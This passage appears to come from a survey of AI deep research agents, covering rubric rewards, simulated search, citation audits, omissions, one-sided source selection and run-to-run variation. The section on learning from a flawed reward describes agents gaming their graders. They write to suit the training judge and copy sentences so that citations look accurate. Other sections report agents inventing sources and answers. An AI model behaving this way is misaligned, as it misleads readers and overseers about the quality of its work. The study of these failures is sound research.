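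Shao and colleagues have some evidence on transfer in the other direction, from closed questions to reports. When they removed the open requests from the imitation stage and left only closed questions, scores fell substantially on every report benchmark. When they removed the closed questions instead, report scores hardly changed, but short-answer scores dropped, especially on 2Wiki. Examples of finding answers were therefore a poor substitute for examples of writing reports, at least for imitation. They did not test whether reinforcement learning on closed questions would carry over better.

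### Rubrics and graders that learn

In DR Tulu, a general-purpose model writes the requirements, and nothing ensures that they match what experts value. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* describes a way to connect rubrics to expert preferences. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree chose the better of two reports on the same request, rather than writing rubrics themselves. The researchers collected more than 5,000 requests with at least three votes on each, so each expert made over 900 choices on average.

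They then used these choices to train a model that writes rubrics. The model proposes a weighted list of requirements, and a judge uses it to score both reports. The model earns +1 if the report the experts preferred scores higher, and −1 otherwise. It loses a further point if a program cannot parse the list, and a model judge adds a mark for the list's general quality. The main reward depends only on which report scores higher, so a rubric that puts the preferred report ahead by one point earns as much as one that puts it ahead by 40.

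The resulting rubrics matched the experts' preferences better than generic ones did, and agents trained on them scored higher on DeepResearch Bench. It is doubtful that their reports were also more accurate. The researchers had removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts voted, so most choices were between two reports that already looked sound. The rubric writer therefore had little reason to give weight to accuracy, and DeepResearch Bench's main score does not measure it.

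A fixed grader has another limitation, which is that an agent can outgrow it. Once every report meets the grader's standards, the scores no longer separate good reports from better ones. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, had one model play both roles, partly because they found that models that write better reports also tend to judge them better. As evaluator, it selects criteria and weights for a request from a permitted set, and it can search for evidence of its own. As writer, it receives the criteria, researches the request and produces several reports. The reward for a report *r* is:

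*R*(*r*) = *a*(*r*) × (1 + Σ *w* × *s*)

Here *a* is a score for validity or accuracy, *w* is the weight of a criterion and *s* is the report's score on it. Suppose a bus report scores 0.8 and 0.6 on two equally weighted criteria. The bracket comes to 1.7, so the reward is 1.7 if *a* is 1 and 0.85 if *a* is 0.5 because half the figures fail the check. Good analysis can't make up for false figures under this formula, but it can when a rubric adds up points.

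The evaluator role has a different reward, which measures how far the reports written under its criteria reach the same conclusions. Zhu and colleagues treat this agreement as a sign that the criteria are stable, not that they are correct. Four reports that all repeat the brochure's 350 km would agree perfectly, and so might four that all recommend that the city study the matter further. The researchers report consistent improvements on deep research benchmarks, but the evaluator's reward does not measure accuracy, which depends on the other half of the method.

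### Simulated search in DR Tulu 2

Search fees are a practical obstacle to training on either kind of task. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (1 December 2026), a training run can generate about 10 million queries, and the fees for the first DR Tulu were about $5,000. Search services also limit how many queries a customer can send per second, so adding processors eventually stops making training faster.

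In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues replaced the live web with a stored copy. They started with a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. A research agent explored the collection from each seed and wrote a training question and a way to grade answers to it. A program then predicted the searches an agent would try on that question and downloaded the matching pages once, and training used only this local copy. They built these training environments for general web search, company finance and scientific literature.

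In their comparison, simulation cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average wait for search results in one attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8. The savings allowed training attempts of up to 150 tool calls, while some earlier open agents had as few as ten. Agents trained in simulation did as well on the live web as agents trained there. Training with a weaker search engine produced a better agent, apparently because the agent had to search more persistently.

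The model, DR-Tulu2-4B, has 4 billion parameters, half as many as its predecessor, and was trained with reinforcement learning alone. It averaged 49.3 over ten benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the model it started from, 39.6 for Tongyi DeepResearch and 52.0 for GPT-5. Local Model Watch's *DR-Tulu2-4B* (2026) reproduces the individual scores from the model's documentation.

| Benchmark | What it scores | DR-Tulu2-4B |
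|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Short answer | 44.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Short answer | 53.1 |
| GAIA | Short answer | 78.7 |
| HLE | Short answer | 31.7 |
| SEAL-0 | Short answer, with conflicting search results | 46.8 |
| FinSearchComp | Short answer about finance | 57.8 |
| HSCodeComp | Customs code for a product | 41.8 |
| DeepSearchQA | Mostly lists | 57.7 |
| FrontierScience-Research | Solution to a science problem, by rubric | 39.0 |
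| DeepResearch Bench II | Report, by rubric | 41.3 |

Of the ten benchmarks, only DeepResearch Bench II scores reports. Eight of the others have answers that a grader can check against a reference, and FrontierScience-Research grades a worked solution, not a cited report. Reports therefore count for one-tenth of the average, although all four of the main benchmarks for the first DR Tulu required long answers. Even with a zero on reports, the new model would have averaged 45.1, well above Tongyi DeepResearch's average.

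The two tasks can also separate systems by different margins. DR-Tulu2-4B is 47 points behind GPT-6 Astra on BrowseComp, but on DeepResearch Bench II it is only 10 points behind LongCat, the best of the four products that Meituan's team tested in September. The scales differ, and the testers may have used different judges, but a buyer who looked only at BrowseComp would expect a much wider gap between the reports.

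### Learning from a flawed reward

Reinforcement learning makes whatever scores well more common, whether or not the developers wanted it. Shao and colleagues saw several examples while training DR Tulu. In one experiment, they trained a model on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, and some of its attempts contained irrelevant Python code. A rubric written in advance did not cover code, so the model was not penalized for it. When GPT-4.1 added requirements during training, one of them penalized such code, and the code became rarer.

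A vague reward can improve one kind of report at the expense of others. The researchers trained one version for 500 steps with the same general grading instruction for every request. Its score on SQAv2 rose from 73.4 to 80.6, but it lost 1.5 points on HealthBench, 3.6 on ResearchQA and 1.9 on DeepResearch Bench, so the average barely moved. Grading requirements based on an initial search raised the average by 2 points, but nearly all of that gain also came from SQAv2. The training requests were all scientific, which probably explains part of the pattern.

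The versions of DR Tulu that earned the highest rewards in training did not always score best on outside benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent partly learned to write what its training judge scored highly and other judges did not. Any bias in a judge would have the same effect. If a judge gives higher scores to long or confident reports, the agent will learn to write them, and its training score will rise even if readers are no better informed.

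An agent can exploit citations in a similar way, by copying sentences word for word from the pages it cites. The citations then look accurate, because a page always supports its own text. GPT-4.1 can add a penalty for copying, but only if it detects the copying in the reports it compares.

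## False statements and citations that do not support them

An agent that copies a sentence from a page can cite that page accurately, but the page may be wrong. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) therefore separates whether each claim in a report is true from whether the cited evidence supports it. An auditor also has to check whether the cited page exists.

### Four kinds of fault

Each invented passage below, from a report on the hydrogen buses, has one fault.

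| Fault | Passage | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | "The buses run 350 km all year." (link to the brochure) | The brochure contains this figure, but the buses managed only 240 km in January. |
| Unsupported claim that is true | "Hydrogen buses emit no carbon dioxide from the exhaust." (no link) | No page that the agent retrieved mentions this. |
| Misattribution | "The filling station cost €4 million." (link to a newspaper article) | The figure comes from the trial report. The article covers only the buses. |
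| Invented source | "Most drivers prefer hydrogen buses." (link to "Driver Attitudes to Clean Fleets") | No such study exists. |

These faults do different amounts of harm. The official can still use the €4 million figure once someone finds the page it came from. The 350 km figure is correctly cited, but a timetable based on it would leave buses without fuel in January. The model probably picked up the exhaust claim from its training text, and a reader loses only the time needed to confirm it. A claim can also have two faults at once. The last passage would be false as well as badly sourced if most drivers actually preferred battery buses.

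Invented sources were common in 2025, especially when models wrote from memory. *ScholarEval* (2025), which had models assess research ideas against the scientific literature, found that up to 90% of the references were invalid in some reports by Llama-3.3-70B and up to 50% in some by Claude 4 Sonnet. Even with web search, a version of GPT-4o wrote one report in which 22% of the links were invalid.

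Published reports can also contain invented references, as one from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG did in June 2026. It is not possible to tell from the references alone which tool, if any, produced them, so the case is not evidence against a particular deep research product. It does suggest that checks before publication can miss an invented reference that a search for its title would reveal.

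### How an audit works

An auditor can be a person or a program. A full audit has five steps:

1. Split the report into claims. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a model lists the verifiable claims in a passage and copies out the web addresses cited for each.
2. Open the cited page and find the relevant passage.
3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim. The judge in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* chooses between "supported", "insufficient" and "contradictory". "Insufficient" covers weak support, missing evidence and pages about something else.
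4. If the cited page does not support the claim, search everything else the agent retrieved. Zhan and colleagues count the claim as a misattribution if another retrieved page supports it, and as a fabrication if none does.
5. Compare the claim with reliable outside sources.

Many audits leave out the comparison with outside sources, so they can show that a claim lacks support but not that it is false.

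People find it difficult to check claims. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested PhD-level specialists on claims whose correct verdicts were already known. Working without help, the specialists got only 60.8% right. They did much better as auditors. When an automatic checker disagreed with an existing verdict, it submitted evidence, and an auditor decided whether to change the verdict. After several rounds, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%. The researchers' automatic checker reached 83.4%.

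Checking claims by hand is also slow. Huang and colleagues point out that one claim can take hours to check and that a report may contain hundreds. The task in Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, was easier, and the graduate students who did it had the agent's source material, but they still took about 10 minutes per sentence. At that rate, a report with 120 claims would take 20 hours to check, which is why most large audits rely on model judges.

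A report can earn a high factuality score by using vague wording and avoiding the statements that are hardest to get right. An auditor can test "the range falls to 240 km", but "cold weather can affect performance" will pass almost any check.

### What the citation audits found

In 2025, *DeepTRACE* audited AI search engines and deep research systems, including products from OpenAI and Perplexity. For each statement in an answer, it recorded which sources the answer cited and which sources supported the statement. Citation accuracy, the share of citations that lead to a supporting source, ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems.

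Zhan and colleagues published DeepHalluBench in January 2026. To build it, they ran two open agents on questions and requests from three existing benchmarks, kept the 75 that produced the most errors, and added 25 questions they had altered to have no answer. The table gives the share of claims with each fault. A claim counts as "fabricated" if nothing in the trace supports it, so some of these claims may be true.

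| System | Fabricated | Misattributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Salesforce (open system) | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% |

The totals for Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI are almost identical, but the mix of faults differs. OpenAI's system linked to the wrong page least often but had the second-highest rate of claims with no source, so a reader who checked only its links would overestimate its reliability. The rates cover the agents' working notes as well as their reports, and the researchers chose tasks that provoke errors, so ordinary reports probably contain fewer faults.

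Some systems readily invented answers to questions that had been altered to have none. Each system had two attempts at every question and needed only one to be correct. Gemini's system never recognised that a question had no answer. Salesforce's recognised this 80% of the time, but it also failed every question that had an answer, so it may have given up easily.

Hand checks of newer systems have found similar problems. *DiffResearch* (2026), which describes a faster way to generate reports, found that the cited source fully supported the claim for 41 of 76 citations, partly for 21 and not at all for 14. In *DealsFlow* (2026), which describes a system that screens start-ups for venture capital investors, two reviewers rated 240 cited claims in 20 reports and found that the sources fully supported 84% of them. Even so, 14 of the reports needed at least one correction. Of the 29 corrections,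 12 toned down claims that went further than their source, and eight removed or replaced unsupported claims.

Overstatement of this kind is hard to notice because the source exists and covers the right subject. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined how systems report whether earlier studies have answered a research question. Six systems received the same papers, found by GPT-6 Astra. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper was a near match for the question. In other parts of the study, most such errors appeared alongside an acknowledgement that the question was still open, so a careful reader could have spotted the contradiction.

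### An audit that changed the ranking

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), which NashNova Research published in November, contains 230 financial requests from real users. It tests 18 configurations, each a model paired with the program that runs it. A model judge first scores every response against a rubric. A second model then audits the claims, checking each one against the trace and, where that evidence is missing or conflicting, against outside sources. Every claim gets one of four outcomes:

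| Outcome | Does the trace support it? | What do reliable sources show? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any result |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | It is right |
| Unverified | No | Not enough to tell |
| Hallucinated | No | It is wrong |

"Hallucinated" has a narrower meaning here than in most papers. If a response repeated the brochure's 350 km, the claim would count as grounded because the error came from the source. The response could still lose points, because the audit deducts for any claim it confirms to be wrong. The deduction is 3 points for a minor error, 12 for one that weakens an important fact or comparison, and 25 for one that reverses the main conclusion. Several errors with the same cause count once.

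In an analysis of the toy company Pop Mart, Kimi K3 reported that the company's shares had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, but the prices it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%.

The audit cut the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in a program called Pi, by 7.6 points, from 95.4 to 87.8, and moved it from first place to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex program, lost only 0.3 points and rose from fifth to first with 89.2. The final scores at the top are close, so the exact order matters less than the size of DeepSeek's loss.

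Experts compared pairs of responses that the two scoring methods had ranked in opposite order, without knowing which model wrote each response. They agreed with the audited score in 66% of cases and with the rubric score alone in 20%. The auditor's verdicts matched expert labels about 92% of the time, roughly as often as the experts agreed with one another.

A system's claims can be true even when its trace does not support them. Only 0.9% of GPT-6 Astra's responses contained a hallucinated claim, but 14.8% of its claims were true without support in the trace, probably because the model knew them from training. For DeepSeek in Pi, the figures were 41.7% and 1.5%. An audit that checked only for support in the trace could easily have judged DeepSeek more reliable than Astra. Across the 18 configurations, 43% to 91% of the claims such an audit would have flagged were true.

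These responses involved less research than most deep research reports. GPT-6 Astra, for example, used a tool only three times in a typical response. Hallucinated claims became more common as requests became more complex, appearing on average in 12% of responses to the simplest requests and 20% of responses to the most complex.

### The chance of a report without errors

In AgenticFinBench, hallucinated claims made up at most 2.4% of any configuration's claims, but up to 47% of responses contained at least one, because each response contains many claims.

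Suppose a report has 120 claims, and each is 98% likely to be right, independently of the others. The expected number of errors is 120 × 0.02 = 2.4. The chance that all 120 claims are right is 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9%. So a developer could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy for a system even if about 91% of its reports contained at least one error.

Errors are seldom independent. If the agent misreads the price of a hydrogen bus, the fleet cost, the comparison with diesel and perhaps the recommendation will also be wrong. Suppose the 120 claims fall into 30 groups of four that are right or wrong together, and each group is 98% likely to be right. The expected number of errors is still 2.4, but the chance of a clean report rises to 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Reports that contain errors have about 5.3 on average, compared with 2.6 when errors are independent.

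Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*. Four agents each wrote one memo per company per quarter, covering 30 companies and 12 quarters, for a total of 1,440 memos. The agents received the companies' official filings and did not search the web. A program extracted 77,272 claims from the memos and compared them with the same filings. The table's "if independent" column applies the calculation above to each agent's average number of claims and error rate.

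| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims the filings contradict | Memos with an error, if independent | Memos with an error, observed | Errors per faulty memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63 | 1.8% | 68% | 37% | 3.0 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 50 | 1.3% | 47% | 41% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48 | 1.2% | 43% | 40% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53 | 1.2% | 47% | 41% | 1.5 |

Codex had the highest error rate per claim but the fewest faulty memos, because its errors clustered. Twenty-five of its 360 memos had six or more errors. About a third of its errors were false statements that a company had not disclosed a figure. In a memo on the retailer Home Depot, Codex missed the sales growth figure of 0.8% in the earnings release and wrote in three separate sections that the company had not disclosed it.

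The true error rates could be somewhat higher or lower. People reviewed 200 of the contradicted claims and confirmed the contradiction in 94% of them. Luo and colleagues did not count as errors a further 5 to 11% of claims that the filings could not settle. Web search would add other risks, such as unreliable pages.

In DeepHalluBench, Zhan and colleagues studied how errors spread by dividing each run into three equal stages and linking errors to earlier ones they seemed to build on. For Gemini's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that later ones built on occurred in the first stage. If an agent wrongly notes early on that the trial buses were a 2021 model, for example, it may search for 2021 prices and then compare them with current diesel prices. But only 0.2 to 1.8% of the agents' planned steps rested on an invented claim, so such spread was fairly rare. The links are also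 uncertain, because the program looked for claims that followed logically from earlier ones, and two claims related in this way can still have separate causes.

### What a spot check can show

Few readers will check all 120 claims. Suppose the official checks 30 at random and finds them all correct. The error rate is then probably below 10%, because at that rate 30 random claims would all be correct only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). But it could still be close to 10%. If nine of the 120 claims were wrong (7.5%), a random sample of 30 would miss all nine about 7% of the time.

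A spot check is much weaker as proof that a report has no errors. If two of the 120 claims are wrong, a random sample of 30 will miss both more than half the time. The sample has to be random, because an official who checks 30 claims from the section on prices learns little about the section on winter range, particularly if errors cluster. But a random sample is as likely to include the date of a press release as the claim that decides the purchase, so it makes sense to check the few decisive claims as well.

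### Errors that arise during writing

An agent can find good evidence and still make unsupported claims in its report. In the ClaimWriter experiment, replacing only the writing stage of a deep research system reduced unsupported claims by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. A short-answer benchmark would probably not detect this improvement, because its grader is given only the final answer.

Hirsch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by tracing faulty citations to the agent that introduced them. They studied three open systems in which some agents search and take notes and a lead agent assembles the final report. On 20 requests from DeepResearch Bench, citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation whose cited sources support them, was 59% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit.

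In AI-Q, 85% of the faults in the final report began with the lead agent. Most of these were citation faults, such as dropping a link or using a note that had none, and about 30% were claims that the agent's material did not support. Extracts copied from single pages were wrong 4% of the time, while 71% of the sampled sentences in notes that combined several pages contained mistakes. Facts therefore tended to get separated from their sources as agents summarised them and passed them on.

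The researchers then tried two small changes on 50 requests. One gave the lead agent the original extracts instead of the notes, and the other told it not to use anything without a citation. Each raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so chance could account for much of that gain. The original extracts raised the share of accurate citations more clearly, from 88% to 94%.

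Neither change noticeably affected the RACE score, which stayed between 52.4 and 52.6. TrajectoryKit's RACE score was close to MS-Agent's, although TrajectoryKit often invented a statistic and cited a page that did not contain it. ClaimProbe, an August 2026 audit, also found omissions and misattributions despite stable rubric scores.

Rubrics can detect false facts if their requirements are specific enough. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors. Rubrics based only on the request failed to score the original above the altered copy in 13% of pairs, compared with 6% for rubrics based on evidence. The two reports in each pair were otherwise identical, so this is an easier test than comparing reports by two different systems, where better structure or broader coverage can outweigh a few false figures in the score.

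Agents may invent details to fill gaps. According to The Decoder, invented content accounted for nearly 20% of the errors in phone maker Oppo's 2025 study of research agents. The publication argued that agents need ways to indicate openly when they lack information.

### Making reports easier to check

Some systems now check their own reports. *Wyvern* (2026) describes one that splits a finished report into claims and compares each with summaries of its cited sources. If a claim seems unsupported, an agent checks it against the full text. The system then corrects imprecise claims and deletes those the full text does not support.

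Self-checking removes many errors but also some correct claims. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, the systems' own checks rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims about near matches, but also three of the 12 correct ones. Checking claims against cited sources cannot catch errors in the sources themselves. When a claim is deleted, the reader may not notice the gap.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose designing reports so that people can check them claim by claim. They argue that as reports become cheap to produce, the main cost for a careful reader is tracing which passage supports which sentence. Their proposed standard has four measures:

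- Provenance coverage concerns how many of the report's claims have a recorded link to evidence.
- Provenance soundness concerns whether that evidence supports the claims.
- Contradiction transparency concerns whether the report reveals where its sources disagree.
- Audit effort concerns how much work a reader has to do to check the report.

They also want the agent to keep a searchable record of how claims and evidence relate, and to check claims while it writes instead of after publication. For the winter range, the record would link the claim to the January test in the trial report and mark the brochure's figure as contradicting it. The official could then compare the two passages without finding the pages again.

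## Omissions, one-sided evidence and differences between runs

A record that links each claim to its evidence helps readers check what is in a report, but it doesn't cover documents the agent never opened. The software developer Simon Willison raised this problem in February 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI launched deep research. He thought readers could catch most invented content by checking the references, but could not easily spot "misinformation by omission", where a crucial detail is missing because the agent's searches did not find it.

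### True sentences that mislead together

Suppose the official's report recommends hydrogen buses and contains these invented sentences, each with a link to a page that supports it.

| Sentence in the report | Fact the agent never found |
|---|---|
| "Another city's hydrogen buses covered 1.2 million km in their first two years." | That city retired the buses in the third year. |
| "A national grant paid 40% of the purchase price." | The grant has closed to new applicants. |
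| "A plant 15 km away makes enough hydrogen for 120 buses." | The plant is due to close next year. |

All three sentences are true, so they would pass a citation audit. A spot check would also miss the omissions, because it can only test claims that are in the report. A rubric would reveal them only if its writer already knew about them, which is why the ClaimProbe audit also measures how many of the necessary facts a report includes.

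Even a typical expert report covers only about half of the questions that analysts ask about its subject. An omission is a serious fault when the missing fact would change the reader's decision, as the plant's closure would.

Ordinary chatbots also leave out facts of this kind, according to *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. The charity did not test deep research. It asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked answers to 22 questions by hand. Where rules differ between the UK's four nations, several models gave one nation's rule without mentioning the differences, so it seemed to apply to all four.

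### Whether the agent read a balanced selection

An agent reads only some of the available documents, and each one it reads influences its next search. If the first page is a press release praising hydrogen buses, the agent may look for more cities that bought them and stop before it finds one that gave them up.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Search Shapes Conclusions*. They fixed a pool of documents for each question and scored each document from −1 to +1 by which side it supported and how strongly. They compared the average score of the documents an agent opened with the average for the whole pool.

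For example, suppose the pool contains ten documents on hydrogen buses, four favourable (+1) and six unfavourable (−1). The pool's average is −0.2, slightly against the buses. An agent that opens three favourable documents and one unfavourable one gets an average of (3 − 1) / 4 = +0.5. It could summarise all four faithfully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

In one test, a public agent program, Open Deep Research, worked on 36 tasks about debatable claims. It searched the same documents in two orders, with either the supporting or the opposing ones first. Each task had three pairs of runs, for a total of 216 runs. After two documents, the average score differed by 0.58 between the two orders. In 49% of runs, it fell into a different category (for, against or neutral) from the average for the whole pool of documents. The two runs in each pair began with the same query, but by the fourth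 search 64% of pairs had different queries.

Two documents are a very small sample, and even a random pair would often differ from the pool's average. Real search engines don't sort pages by opinion, and commercial agents read many more than two. The difference between the two orders was smaller, at 0.24, in the researchers' main test, which used 200 medical questions and four rounds of searching.

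Xiao and colleagues also propose a correction. Before the search, a model predicts the score of every document in the pool. The method then adjusts the average prediction using the prediction errors for the documents the agent opened, with more weight on those it was unlikely to open. This reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23 in the test with Open Deep Research, but only from 0.17 to 0.16 in the main test. With Open Deep Research, the unadjusted predictions had an error of 0.24, so they account for most of the gain. The method requires a list of every available document and the probability that the agent would open each one, which the reader of a commercial report does not have.

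### Kinds of sources and conflicts between them

Products can choose quite different kinds of sources for the same request. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes a test of the deep research features in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each was asked three times for research articles on a prompting technique, with reviews and non-research sources excluded. ChatGPT and Claude complied. Gemini cited 5 to 10 blogs, tutorials and similar pages per run, along with 3 to 8 reviews, and invented three references across the three runs.

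Sources that agree are not necessarily independent. In DeepHalluBench, agents tended to favour evidence they found early or repeatedly, which is unreliable when ten news sites have copied one press release. Xiao and colleagues also cite the DeepFact study, which documented reports with well-supported citations that conflicted with the broader scientific evidence.

Yu and colleagues found that agents sometimes ignore a conflict between sources or rely on only one of them. A good report on the buses would give both range figures, explain where each comes from, and advise the official to plan with the lower one.

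### When the user states a priority

Users can also influence what an agent selects. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. One agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the other on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Some prompts asked for special attention to long-term growth potential, some to long-term business resilience, and some gave no priority. Each agent ran each version of the prompt six times, producing 36 reports. Sharma labelled the reports and all 450 search queries without knowing which prompt had led to them, and Suchdev checked a sample.

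The agents mostly followed the instruction. Of the 24 reports with a requested priority, 21 focused on it, and all 12 reports without one balanced growth and resilience. But the two agents judged growth differently. The table shows how many of the six reports in each group named one company as stronger on the requested priority.

| Priority | OpenAI model | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 4 chose Microsoft, taking risk or predictability into account | 2 chose Alphabet, which was growing faster |
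| Resilience | 6 chose Microsoft, citing its lower exposure to economic and advertising downturns | 3 chose Microsoft, citing its credit ratings |

A user who asked about growth could therefore get opposite answers from the two agents. Neither agent asked what the user meant by growth.

The priority had less effect on the research. The Anthropic agent's search words overlapped by 41% between runs with the same prompt and by 33% between runs with different prompts, but the sources it found and cited did not differ detectably. Neither the searches nor the sources of the OpenAI agent differed detectably between prompts. Whatever the prompt, 94% of its citations went to the same nine documents, mostly company filings. Filings are good sources for revenue figures, but they describe the companies' prospects from the companies' point of view.

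The study covers one pair of companies on one day, and six runs per version may be too few to detect small differences. The agents were also models with web search rather than commercial deep research products, and the researchers did not check the financial claims.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, which covered 24 tasks and five families of models. They changed one fact about the user at a time, so that two requests for a backpacking trip in Southeast Asia, for example, differed only in whether the traveller was male or female. In an early part of the study, both versions of a request led the agent to the same broad question in 363 of 390 comparisons.

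In the main part, model judges assessed whether the searches and final recommendations suited the user described in the request or a different user. A score of 1 meant a clear match with the right user, 0 meant no difference between the two, and −1 meant a match with the wrong one. The searches averaged 0.15 and the recommendations 0.83, so the facts about the user seem to have affected the recommendations more than the searches. However, the scores are not strictly comparable, the judges could not settle 37% of the pairs of recommendations, and the surviving records of human checks are limited.

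Such changes can serve the user well. A woman travelling alone may want different safety advice from a man, and an investor interested in growth should find growth discussed first. The changes become bias when the agent leaves out or distorts facts that the user needs. If the official mentions that the council is keen on hydrogen, the agent can reasonably spend more of the report on how to make hydrogen work, but it should still report that the plant is closing.

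By this standard, the reports on Microsoft and Alphabet did fairly well. Agents often acknowledged the strengths of the company they ranked lower, and the Anthropic agent wrote in one growth report that Microsoft "offers more downside protection". The bigger problem is that a reader may not notice which meaning of growth the agent chose. Sharma and Suchdev suggest that agents should show their criteria before they start, so that users can change them, but have not tested this.

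### Searches that end too soon

Some facts are missing because the agent stopped searching before it found them, as GPT-5-mini often did in Yu and colleagues' traces. In another of Xiao and colleagues' experiments, agents allowed ten rounds of search stopped after about five on average.

Choubey, Huang and colleagues (2026), researchers at the software company Salesforce, proposed a remedy in *Don't Stop Early*. They point out that some parts of a request have plenty of evidence and others very little, so it is often unclear when an agent has enough. Their system sets the standard in advance:

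1. A model writes an outline of the questions that the report must answer and checks it for gaps. It does not search at this stage, so that material that is easy to find cannot pull the outline off course.
2. A planner turns the questions into research steps and works out which steps depend on others.
3. At the start of each step, the agent lists the information it must collect before it can finish.
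4. The agent searches until it judges that it has everything on the list.
5. The system compares the results with the outline and adds steps where something is missing.

For the bus request, the list for hydrogen supply might include each nearby plant, its output, its price and how long it will stay open. The last item would give the agent a reason to look for the planning document that mentions the closure.

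The researchers tested the system on briefings that help sales staff prepare for meetings with ten customer companies. Each briefing received a score from 1 to 5 on each of 124 questions. The table compares the full system with versions that each lacked one part.

| Version | Average coverage | Questions scoring 4 or 5 | Web searches | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.31 | 82.1% | 327 | 47 |
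| Without finishing lists | 4.02 | 73.7% | 224 | 43 |
| Without the outline check | 3.94 | 70.8% | 216 | 42 |
| Without the outline | 3.80 | 67.3% | 198 | 40 |

Without the finishing lists, the agents ran 31% fewer web searches and their briefings covered less. The full system took only four minutes longer, partly because it ran independent steps in parallel.

The evidence comes from ten cases of one task with a fixed template, and the system ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026. The coverage score measures how usefully a briefing answers each question, but not whether its facts are correct. The agent writes its own finishing list, so it can still overlook something that neither the outline nor the list mentions.

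More searching does not always help. In tests of the first DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues found that scores typically levelled off at about five tool calls per request, though they occasionally kept rising up to ten. A fixed minimum number of searches would waste effort on easy requests, which is a reason to use a list of what the agent has to find instead.

### The same request, sent again

Chance also affects what a report contains. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two runs can begin with slightly different queries and move further apart as each builds on its own results. Search engines add to the variation. Shao and colleagues got noticeably different results when they sent the same query twice within a short time, and the differences were larger a week later. *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) studies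 this variation and models a run as a series of decisions about what information to gather.

On 27 April 2026, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent the same cybersecurity request to Google's standard deep research agent ten times. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* compares the names (companies, products, hacker groups and so on) and cited pages in the resulting reports. For each pair of reports, they calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both reports divided by the number in at least one of them.

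The median index of overlap between reports was 0.12 for names and just over 0.01 for cited pages. Two reports of typical size, each with about 160 names and 79 cited pages, would share about 34 names and only one or two pages. Hacker groups and countries recurred most often, probably because their number is limited, while security products and techniques hardly recurred. The tenth report still included names that were not in the first nine.

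The table compares these results with two other tests. The last column converts the overlap into the share of one report's sources that would reappear in another report with the same number of sources.

| System | Runs | Overlap of sources | Sources that reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's agent, cybersecurity request | 10 | 1% | 2% |
| Gemini, research articles | 3 | 9% | 17% |
| Claude, research articles | 3 | 23% | 37% |
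| ChatGPT, research articles | 3 | 31% | 47% |
| Agent on Claude Sonnet 5, Microsoft and Alphabet | 18 | 5% | 10% |
| Agent on GPT-5.6 Terra, Microsoft and Alphabet | 18 | 44% | 61% |

The requests differ too much to support a ranking of products, and the Microsoft and Alphabet runs include prompts with different priorities. Pykälä and Kaski also counted two web addresses as different sources even if the pages had the same information. They studied one request to one system, so other requests might give more consistent results.

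Reports that cite different sources can still reach similar conclusions. The agent on Claude Sonnet 5 cited mostly new sources in each run, but none of its 18 reports named an overall winner. The agent on GPT-5.6 Terra reused many sources between runs, but its conclusions varied more. When the request stated no priority, two of its reports favoured Microsoft overall and four named no winner. One user could therefore receive a firm recommendation while another with the same request received none.

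Benchmarks can hide this variation because they average over many tasks. *TaxoBench* repeated its tests three times, and the strongest and weakest agents stayed the same although individual scores changed. Scores varied more when agents searched for papers themselves than when every model received the same papers to sort, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the search.

### What a reader can do

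A reader who wants to find omissions has to look outside the report, for example by searching for the strongest source against its main conclusion. The official could look for cities that gave up hydrogen buses and for news about the nearby plant, which might take ten minutes. Researchers do not seem to have tested how often such a search turns up something important.

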